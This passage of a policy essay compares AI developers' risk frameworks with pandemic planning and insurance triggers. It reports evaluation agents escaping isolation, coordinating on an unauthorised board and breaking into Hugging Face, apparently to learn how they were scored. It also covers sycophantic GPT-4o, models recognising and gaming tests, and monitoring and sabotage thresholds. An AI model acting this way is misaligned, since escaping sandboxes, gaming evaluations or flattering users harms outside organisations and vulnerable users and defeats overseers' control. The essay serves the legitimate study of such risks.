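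OpenAI also publishes the criteria by which it chooses. It gives a danger full treatment, as a "Tracked Category", if the danger meets five conditions:

- Someone can describe a plausible chain of events by which AI would cause the harm.
- OpenAI can build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe, by the definition above.
- Nobody could cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
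- People would feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

Tracked Categories have thresholds and required safeguards. Dangers that don't meet every condition for tracking but still worry OpenAI become Research Categories, which the company studies without setting thresholds.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, covers two groups of risks. One is misuse by people, and the other combines automated AI research with misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

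| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Tracked | Listed |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No threshold since February 2026 | Research only | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Listed |
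| Misaligned models | Threshold for sabotage in high-stakes settings | Research only, with some safeguards required under cybersecurity | Listed |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in April 2025 | Listed since September 2025 |

The three lists fully match on only two dangers: chemical and biological weapons, and automated AI research. Anthropic's column has gaps for cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, but the company covers both in the separate compliance framework it wrote for California law. It describes its policy as deliberately incomplete.

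### What they added and dropped

Anthropic added sabotage to the dangers its policy covers after its own models became hard to assess. Sabotage here means a model interfering with work people rely on it for, such as training its successor or producing evidence about its own safety. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a full case about such risks only once a model crossed the threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it judged that the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks after publishing the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave sabotage its own threshold.

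The new entry, sabotage, commits Anthropic to less than the older ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, sets out what the company promises to do regardless of what its competitors do. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep its existing protections or stronger ones. At the sabotage threshold, it will describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring.

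The same rewrite narrowed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to cover only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's changelog describes that version only as a comprehensive rewrite, so its reasons can only be inferred. OpenAI's reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently may offer a clue. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, OpenAI points out that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that a bomb-maker would need fissile material, and that no company can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The need for fissile material is a reason to think the danger is small, but the secrecy only suggests that it is hard to measure. A developer that drops a danger because it is hard to measure should hand it to somebody who can measure it, in this case a government.

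Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's first framework, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The company dropped it in April 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI now handles persuasion through usage rules that restrict political campaigning and investigators who look for influence operations. Persuasion also fits the five conditions poorly. Propaganda tends to work slowly and other people can answer it, so its harm is seldom immediate or beyond remedy.

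Google DeepMind made the opposite decision five months later. It added "harmful manipulation", which Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes as the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) then tried to measure this ability in experiments that randomly assigned people to read material without AI, talk to a model with no explicit instruction to manipulate them, or talk to one with such an instruction. The researchers compared participants' attitudes before and after, and also examined their behaviour. Even so, the company calls the new threshold "exploratory", and a change of attitude in an experiment falls far short of showing that a model could sway an election.

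OpenAI has since returned manipulation to one of its lists. The governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May includes it because the EU's code of practice names it among the risks that companies must assess. The framework describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, because OpenAI believes that monitoring after release will usually do more good than tests beforehand. The two companies agree that the danger exists but disagree about whether a test before release can reveal much about it.

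### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on a large number of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools and work through a task without a person directing each step. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days (METR, 2026). Early accounts had described one or two agents. The investigators found that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents' main purpose seems to have been to find out how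 OpenAI scored the evaluation.

OpenAI's framework had anticipated much of this. Cybersecurity was a Tracked Category, and OpenAI warned in that entry that a model able to get past sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers run untrusted software) or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. One Research Category, Long-range Autonomy, covered models that carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and OpenAI gave a cyberattack as its example. Another covered models that undermine the safeguards placed on them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had objected that cybersecurity was the only category in which a high rating required safeguards against misalignment, but that was the right category for this incident.

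The framework was much weaker at anticipating when the danger would arise. No model had yet been rated Critical, and below that rating the framework required protections against misuse only before release, and protections against misalignment only before large-scale use inside the company. Staff were supposed to test a model, compare the results with the thresholds and then add whatever safeguards were due. That order makes sense only if the testing itself is safe. But a good test has to bring out everything a model can do, and testers often lower safeguards to achieve that. The break-in happened during such a test, before the safeguards required for release were due.

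The thresholds also describe what one model can do, alone or with a person's help, but not what a thousand copies can do when they share their findings. The closest the categories come to covering this is a mention of models colluding with the models that oversee them.

In July, OpenAI mainly monitored frontier training runs and internal use of its best models, which it considered the riskiest because they combined strong capabilities with access to sensitive systems. It did not monitor the agents that escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

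OpenAI's governance framework, published six weeks earlier, came closest to describing the event. Its definition of "loss of control" includes both a model evading its developer's controls and autonomous conduct that would be theft or another serious crime if a person did it. But the framework applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only in some cases.

There were also signs the month before, when METR (2026) rated incidents in a progress report by how far agents had knowingly exceeded their instructions. Its examples of overreach included breaking out of sandboxes and using exploits to reach the internet.

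The break-in killed nobody and cost far less than hundreds of billions of dollars, and a framework for catastrophes does not have to prevent every crime, so OpenAI's list arguably missed nothing. But the same lapse with a more capable model could have been much worse, and OpenAI itself concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. By November, the company was setting out its safeguards by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*, with separate measures for research, internal use and release.

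A longer list of dangers would probably not have helped. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, Axios reported. OpenAI tracked cyberattacks and Anthropic's policy had no threshold for them, yet both companies had the same kind of accident. Both seem to have assumed that testing is safe, much as British planners assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic.

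### Harm from flattering chatbots

None of the three lists covers the harm that sycophantic chatbots can do by telling users what they want to hear, even when a user is deluded or in despair. On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing its current framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily and endorsed so many bad ideas that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before the release.

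In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed, but several families have sued the company over deaths.

The framework dropped persuasion that same month, but keeping it would probably have made little difference. The category dealt with models that can talk people into things, and a flattering model mostly agrees with what people already think. Google DeepMind's definition of manipulation wouldn't have covered this case either, because it requires somebody to misuse the model, and nobody was misusing GPT-4o.

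OpenAI's conditions would also exclude this harm. A suicide is irreversible, but the deaths happen one at a time, and no single event meets the framework's threshold. The UK's planners similarly kept emergency plans separate from everyday public health. A developer can reasonably leave such harms out of a framework for catastrophes if it deals with them properly elsewhere, with dedicated tests and someone who has the authority to delay a release. In April 2025 OpenAI had rules for how its models should behave, including one against sycophancy, but no test for whether an update broke that rule.

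### The pull of the most recent event

People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This happened in pandemic planning, where the UK, Taiwan and South Korea all prepared with their most recent outbreaks in mind.

The habit is not always harmful, because a recent event is good evidence that a danger belongs on the list. But it doesn't reliably show what form the danger will take next time. After SARS, the UK had good reason to expect another coronavirus, though not to expect one that would be as easy to stop.

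AI developers have already revised lists of dangers that reflected their concerns at the time. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further study, explaining that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

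In late 2026, AI companies are inclined to focus on agents that break out of their test environments. Most of the measures OpenAI announced in August concern sandboxes, network access and the monitoring of agents that use tools. These measures were overdue, but they would do little about a user who extracts advice on a biological weapon from a released chatbot over several weeks. No agent leaves its sandbox, and the conversation may look like ordinary biology. If a company staffs its new defences by moving people away from biological testing, it will be well prepared for a repeat of July 2026 but less prepared than before for other dangers.

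### Scenarios, surprises and shared defences

Hallett recommended that the UK stop relying on a single reasonable worst case and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. AI developers could do the same. A cyberattack, for instance, might begin in any of these ways:

- A criminal uses a released model to write attack tools.
- A foreign state steals the model's weights and removes its safeguards.
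- An employee misuses an internal version with fewer restrictions.
- Agents break out during training or testing, with no malicious person involved.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests and banning abusive accounts help against the criminal, but they do nothing about the thief and little about the employee or the agents. For each scenario, whoever writes a framework can ask what the first sign would be, who would see it and which safeguard would already be in place. OpenAI's 2025 framework answers these questions well for the criminal but poorly for the escaping agents.

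Health planners have also begun to group diseases by how they spread. In 2023 the WHO launched an initiative based on this approach, starting with diseases that spread through breathing, so that one plan can cover influenza, a coronavirus or something new. OpenAI's framework is partly arranged in a similar way. Its appendix sorts safeguards by where the threat comes from, with one set against malicious users, another against misaligned models and a third for security. Biological and cyber dangers can both arise by any of these routes, so a developer that plans by route is less likely to overlook one.

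Some dangers will not be on anyone's list. The WHO reserved a place for them with "Disease X", and OpenAI promised in its 2023 framework to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Under the five conditions in its 2025 framework, however, an unknown danger cannot become a Tracked Category, because nobody can describe a plausible chain of events or design a test for a danger that has yet to be identified.

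After the break-in, Pachocki said "For AI, you should expect the unexpected", which is sensible but doesn't tell staff what to do. A category for unlisted dangers needs a trigger like any other. Since nobody can describe the danger in advance, the trigger has to be a surprise, such as a model succeeding at something its testers had predicted it could not do, or an incident that fits none of the existing categories. The framework could then require a named person to decide within a few days whether to restrict the model. The unauthorised message board in July would have met this trigger well before METR counted the messages, if somebody had been watching.

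That requires defences that do not depend on guessing the danger correctly. OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of its more capable models as they produce each piece of text, whenever they train or take tests with tools. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The system could catch a model stealing data, sabotaging research or attacking an outside company, even if nobody foresaw why it would do so.

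This is close to Whitty's argument for general capabilities over detailed plans, and it has the same limit. Nobody expected to use mass testing, so the UK did not build it, and OpenAI left its evaluation unmonitored for much the same reason. For general defences to work against surprises, developers have to apply them by default and justify each exception.

### Why a list of everything is no answer

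An obvious objection to covering every danger is that the framework would then commit nobody to anything. Each danger needs tests, a threshold, safeguards and an account of how it might happen, all of which take expert staff. Hammond's emergency planners did not have enough staff to plan for many scenarios. A company that adds twenty dangers without adding staff will probably end up with vague entries and superficial tests. Google DeepMind seems to accept this reasoning. When it revised its framework in September 2025, it said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025).

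Recent additions support the objection. OpenAI's entry for manipulation has no tiers, so no test result can trigger a response. Anthropic's entry for sabotage mainly requires the company to write about the problem. An outsider who counted categories would credit both companies with broader coverage, though neither entry would by itself stop a release.

The objection is a reason to keep the list of full triggers short, but it doesn't justify leaving everything else out. A developer can keep a short list of dangers with thresholds and binding responses, and a longer list of dangers to watch. Each danger on the longer list needs somebody in charge of it and a date by which the company will move it to the short list, drop it or explain the delay. OpenAI's Research Categories come fairly close to this. Some already have consequences. If a model has dangerous capabilities in a Tracked Category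 and can also act alone for long periods, the company requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. Others commit the company to little. For models that can copy themselves and resist shutdown, the potential response is to make the danger a Tracked Category, but OpenAI doesn't say when.

### Where the comparison with pandemics breaks down

Influenza planners could draw on four pandemics in about a century to estimate how often one might occur, how many people it might infect and how widely its severity might vary. No AI system has caused a catastrophe as large as those the frameworks describe, so developers have to reason from small incidents, experiments and argument. OpenAI acknowledges that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. A near miss such as the Hugging Face break-in is therefore more useful evidence for an AI developer than a minor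 outbreak is for a health ministry. That also makes it easier to give the latest near miss too much weight.

The past frequency of AI disasters would be a doubtful guide in any case, because the risk depends on what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in the idea that a careful company can build AI safely, but the events of July support his point, since OpenAI chose to run the evaluation and chose which work to monitor. A developer's list of dangers should therefore include its own activities, such as training, testing and internal use, as well as what outsiders might do with its products.

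Developers can also pause training or release. OpenAI interrupted part of its training for two weeks after the break-in and kept its largest planned run on hold. In late November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. British planners had at least some excuse for preparing only to cope with a virus, because they could not pause it. An AI developer has much less excuse, although its rivals may continue if it pauses alone.

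Finally, a model, unlike a virus, may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may detect tests more often than the company believes. A developer should therefore be slow to remove a danger from its list just because the latest model showed no sign of it.

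## Choosing what to measure

After listing a danger, health officials and AI developers have to choose a measurement that will show when it has arrived. They usually can't measure the danger itself in time, so they measure something related, such as laboratory-confirmed cases or correct answers to virology questions, and hope that it rises and falls with the danger.

### Five qualities of a trigger

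Madhav and colleagues list five qualities that a trigger needs if the people affected are to accept it:

- Simple: people can tell roughly what would set it off.
- Transparent: everyone involved has the same data and the same calculations.
- Objective: it depends on things that people can measure reliably and consistently.
- Verifiable: an independent party can confirm whether its conditions hold.
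- Agreed in advance: nobody has to settle the rules during the crisis.

A trigger with all five qualities is easy to trust and hard to dispute afterwards, but it may still fit the danger badly and produce false alarms or missed events. Madhav and colleagues treat fit as a separate task. They want designers to pick quantities that correlate with the losses at stake, then test the draft trigger against past and simulated outbreaks and revise it where it gives the wrong result. These changes tend to add conditions, which make the trigger less simple and harder to check.

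In one of their examples, an insurance policy for Nipah, a deadly virus found in South Asia, pays once 20 people have died. An outbreak infects 40 people, of whom 20 recover and 19 die within three weeks. The last patient dies in a clinic a week later, so the policy pays for an outbreak that has just ended. The money could still cover what the country has already spent, but the investors who provided it might reasonably call this a false alarm. The World Bank had already tried the obvious fix, which is to require that cases are still rising.

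### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank created its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when donors were slow to send money. According to the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly*, the WHO's estimate of the cost of an effective response rose with the delay, from $5 million in the first month to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

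Most of the facility's money came from investors, who earned a return but stood to lose their capital if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives these conditions for a coronavirus:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- The rolling total of cases had reached 250.
- At least 250 people had died in countries that the World Bank lends to.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
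- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- Cases in the countries that the World Bank lends to were growing exponentially.

Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* lists seven conditions and the World Bank lists six, but in both accounts all of them had to be met at the same time.

The growth condition caused the most trouble. Meenan describes it as an acceleration in newly reported cases over 12 weeks, which an outside firm, AIR Worldwide, calculated from WHO figures. Early case reports fluctuate, so a long window gives a steadier measure. Meenan suspects the condition also kept premiums down by making a payout less likely. But the method was complicated, and Madhav and colleagues note that outsiders could not easily get the documentation and data needed to repeat the calculation.

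| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Twelve weeks had passed since China reported the outbreak |
| 31 March | Start of the first period that satisfied the growth condition |
| 13 April | End of the data needed to establish this |
| 16 April | Date of AIR's report |
| 17 April | AIR reports that COVID-19 has met every condition |
| 27 April | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
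| 30 September | The last of the money has reached them |

Sources disagree about when COVID-19 met the conditions. Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds* gives 31 March, while Madhav and colleagues give 17 April. The dates differ because, according to the World Bank, AIR assessed growth one week at a time, using figures from that week and the next. The week beginning 31 March was the first to pass, but nobody could know this until the following week's figures were in. The date that matters for anyone waiting for the money is 17 April, eleven weeks after the WHO had declared an emergency.

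By then, 59 countries eligible for the money had reported 4,653 cases between them. Although these were only 0.62% of the world's total, which makes the payment look early, Meenan argues that a simpler measure would have shown a severe international outbreak much sooner because so many countries were affected. The facility paid the maximum it could for a coronavirus, and donors had spent only $107.2 million on premiums. That success was partly luck, since Meenan thinks the growth condition might not have been met if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

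Requiring every condition at once makes such misses more likely. Suppose a real crisis has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of seven conditions. It then meets all seven only 48% of the time. The facility's conditions were related, so the true figure would have been higher, but adding a condition can lower it and never raise it.

Insurers have had better results with earthquakes than with pandemics. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, a Caribbean insurance fund based its payment on the magnitude and announced within hours that it would pay. Magnitude is available at once and is closely related to the damage. No single measure of a pandemic is both as quickly available and as closely related to the harm.

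### How the facility missed Ebola

From 2018 to 2020 the Democratic Republic of Congo had the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, which killed more than 2,200 people. The insurance paid nothing because it required 20 deaths in a second country, and only four people died in Uganda, after a family crossed the border. The Center for Global Development says more people may have died there than were recorded.

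Madhav and colleagues partly defend the trigger. They argue that its designers meant to cover epidemics affecting several countries, so critics should dispute that choice rather than the calculation. This is a fair point about where the mistake lay. But whether an epidemic has crossed a border is a poor guide to how many people are dying in any one country, and the facility was meant to get money to an epidemic before it grew.

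The facility also had a smaller fund of donors' money, the cash window, which a steering body could release at its discretion. At the Congolese government's request, the window paid $50 million towards this epidemic, after paying $11.4 million for a smaller one earlier in 2018. The money moved within days of approval. The window could therefore fund a response even though the formal trigger had missed the epidemic, but a country could not count on that beforehand. Madhav and colleagues recommend that a cash window have written rules on what it is for and who decides, and perhaps a low minimum, such as a set number of laboratory-confirmed deaths.

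### Tests reserved for travellers

Several of the World Bank's conditions depended on laboratory confirmation, which is scarcest in the poor countries the facility was meant to help. Rich countries had a similar problem in early 2020, because the number of cases they found depended on whom they agreed to test.

Tests were scarce in January and February, so health authorities in many countries reserved them mainly for people with symptoms who had recently been in an affected area or close to a known patient. The UK first tested travellers from Wuhan, extended this to travellers from several other Asian countries and territories on 7 February, and later in the month included those from parts of northern Italy. The rule was sensible as long as almost everyone infected had come from abroad. Once the virus was spreading locally, the rule excluded the people whose tests would have revealed this.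 Officials then saw no local cases, which seemed to confirm that travellers were the right people to test.

Doctors in Italy and the United States uncovered local spread by seeking tests for patients who did not meet national testing criteria. On 20 February an anaesthetist in Codogno, a town in Lombardy, decided to test a man in his thirties who had severe pneumonia but had not been to China. He had COVID-19, and investigators later identified people in the region whose symptoms had started in January. In California, doctors asked to test a patient in intensive care who had neither travelled nor met a known case. The patient did not fit the federal criteria and waited several days for a test. The positive result came on 26 February, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention widened its criteria the next day.

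The UK's 2011 strategy called for a change in response once infection was spreading among people with no link to a known case. A rule that limited testing to people with such a link or recent travel could not detect such spread. England partly closed this gap in late February, when it began testing some patients in hospitals and general practices regardless of their travel history. Researchers in Seattle, without waiting for regulators' approval, tested nasal swabs they had collected for an influenza study and found the new virus in a teenager who had not travelled.

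This kind of sampling costs much less than testing everyone, and it checks whether the rule selects the right people to test. OpenAI had no such check in July 2026, so it collected no measurements from the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A developer could monitor a random sample of its "low-risk" work the same way it monitors the rest.

### The zone of ambiguity in biology

AI developers also have trouble interpreting the measurements they do collect. In a February 2026 review of its policy, Anthropic reported that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its main example was biology. Its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer cite low scores as evidence of low risk. As Karnofsky had pointed out, passing does not show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon also takes manual skill, equipment and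 patience. Anthropic calls the range where neither conclusion is justified a "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it concedes that its case to them is weak because it is uncertain itself. An ambiguous result also lets a company choose the interpretation it finds least burdensome.

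The obvious alternative is to measure something closer to the harm by watching people use a model in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind but found the results ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic did not name the trial. The most likely candidate is the one that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the largest public study of its type.

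The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the ordinary internet but no language models. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Three core tasks modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

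Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The models made no detectable difference on this main measure, which was chosen before the trial. But with nine successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results across tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

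Other results also pointed to some benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

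This result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, which scored well on written tests but had not turned novices into virologists. By February 2026, when the results appeared, developers had released several generations of stronger models, and no one knows how the same novices would have done with those. The trial was objective and measured the danger far more directly than any quiz, but it was too slow to control the release of a model. Its best use may be to calibrate the quick tests by showing how much a model with a given score helps novices in the lab.

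A framework also needs a rule for unclear evidence. It can require safeguards once tests show that a model has a given ability, or require them unless tests show that the model lacks it. The two rules give the same result for a very weak or very strong model, but when the tests are inconclusive, only the second requires safeguards. OpenAI effectively used the second rule in August 2026, when it slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

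### Models that recognise a test

Quick biology tests used to support one firm conclusion, that a model that failed them was not yet dangerous. That conclusion is valid only if the model was trying to pass. A model that recognises it is being tested may hold back its abilities or behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

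Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. In September 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that accompanied Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of a test to see whether its behaviour changed. In some scenarios the model misbehaved more often, so its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test.

These are old models by the standards of late 2026, and the problem is likely to grow. Pachocki of OpenAI expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Dangerous behaviour in a test therefore deserves more weight than its absence. A model that breaks out of a sandbox has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being tested, while one that stays inside may have lacked the ability or inclination to escape, or suspected that it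 was being watched.

### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly relied on the amount of computation used to train a model, which the model cannot influence. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an auditor can check it against records of the chips used and the hours they ran. Compute does better on the five qualities than any test of dangerous ability does.

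Training computation is becoming a worse measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of it. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier. If McCandlish counts computation as the Californian law does, a trigger at 10²⁶ operations would have missed them.

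Compute can still help a regulator decide which models to examine more closely. A rough measure with a low threshold is good enough for that purpose, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than an unnecessary halt to a release.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can then test it on text it has not seen by recording the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next and averaging −ln *p* over the whole text. This average is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of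 one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it nine-tenths would score 0.11.

OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

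Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. This is an if-then commitment triggered by a number instead of a described ability. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be and suspects that nobody is testing for them yet.

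The proposal's main attraction is that a limit on general ability would also cover dangers that nobody has thought of, whereas most frameworks can respond only to dangers that somebody has listed. The score should also be less vulnerable to a model that recognises tests, since it comes from predicting ordinary text rather than from behaviour in a staged scenario. It also tracks efficiency gains that compute misses, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers the score to compute for this reason.

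Companies' per-token scores are hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits the word in two and gives each half 1/2. Both give the whole word the same probability, since 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but the first scores 1.39 per token and the second 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look much closer to any limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this distortion. The companies would still need a common set of texts that none of them had trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build one.

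A more serious reason to doubt perplexity is that, as Mowshowitz observes, it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models improved enormously. In July 2025, during that period, OpenAI began treating a new model as High in biology. Madhav and colleagues advise testing any trigger against past events. Tested this way, a perplexity limit would miss one of the most important changes of those years.

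### Kaplan's reply

Most of the improvement in that period came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Pretraining loss does not reflect that stage. This was the first of three objections that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures.

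The figures he used appear in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its log-perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but subtler tricks are possible, and some changes to a company's training methods would be hard to classify as cheating or honest research.

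He also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If he is right, measuring only pretraining would make models more dangerous.

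Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, roughly estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about 52% as fast as capability among the best such models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies, because they would put more effort into the later stages of training if pretraining were off limits.

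By Larsen and colleagues' account, Pachocki's post acknowledges that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining, is hard to compare between companies, has an unknown lower limit and is not directly connected to tests that a developer can act on. He also proposed limits based on "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap because they think an imperfect standard would slow development and could improve over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could leap ahead if the limit were lifted or someone broke it. They also note that Pachocki does not say who would judge compliance.

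Kaplan would add three measures: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more directly related to the danger than perplexity is, but harder to measure well. Capability scores depend on benchmarks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete while loss has remained useful. A model that can evade monitoring may also recognise when it is being tested for that ability. The speed of research has no agreed unit, and AI companies hold the best evidence about it. Kaplan's case against using perplexity alone is therefore strong, but these difficulties weaken the case for dropping it.

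### Using several measures

If no single measure is both easy to check and a good fit, a framework needs several, and its author must decide how to combine them. The World Bank's insurance paid out only if every condition was met, which suited investors who feared losing their money to a false alarm. A developer that copies this rule will miss real dangers, because one reassuring result can prevent a response even when several others are worrying.

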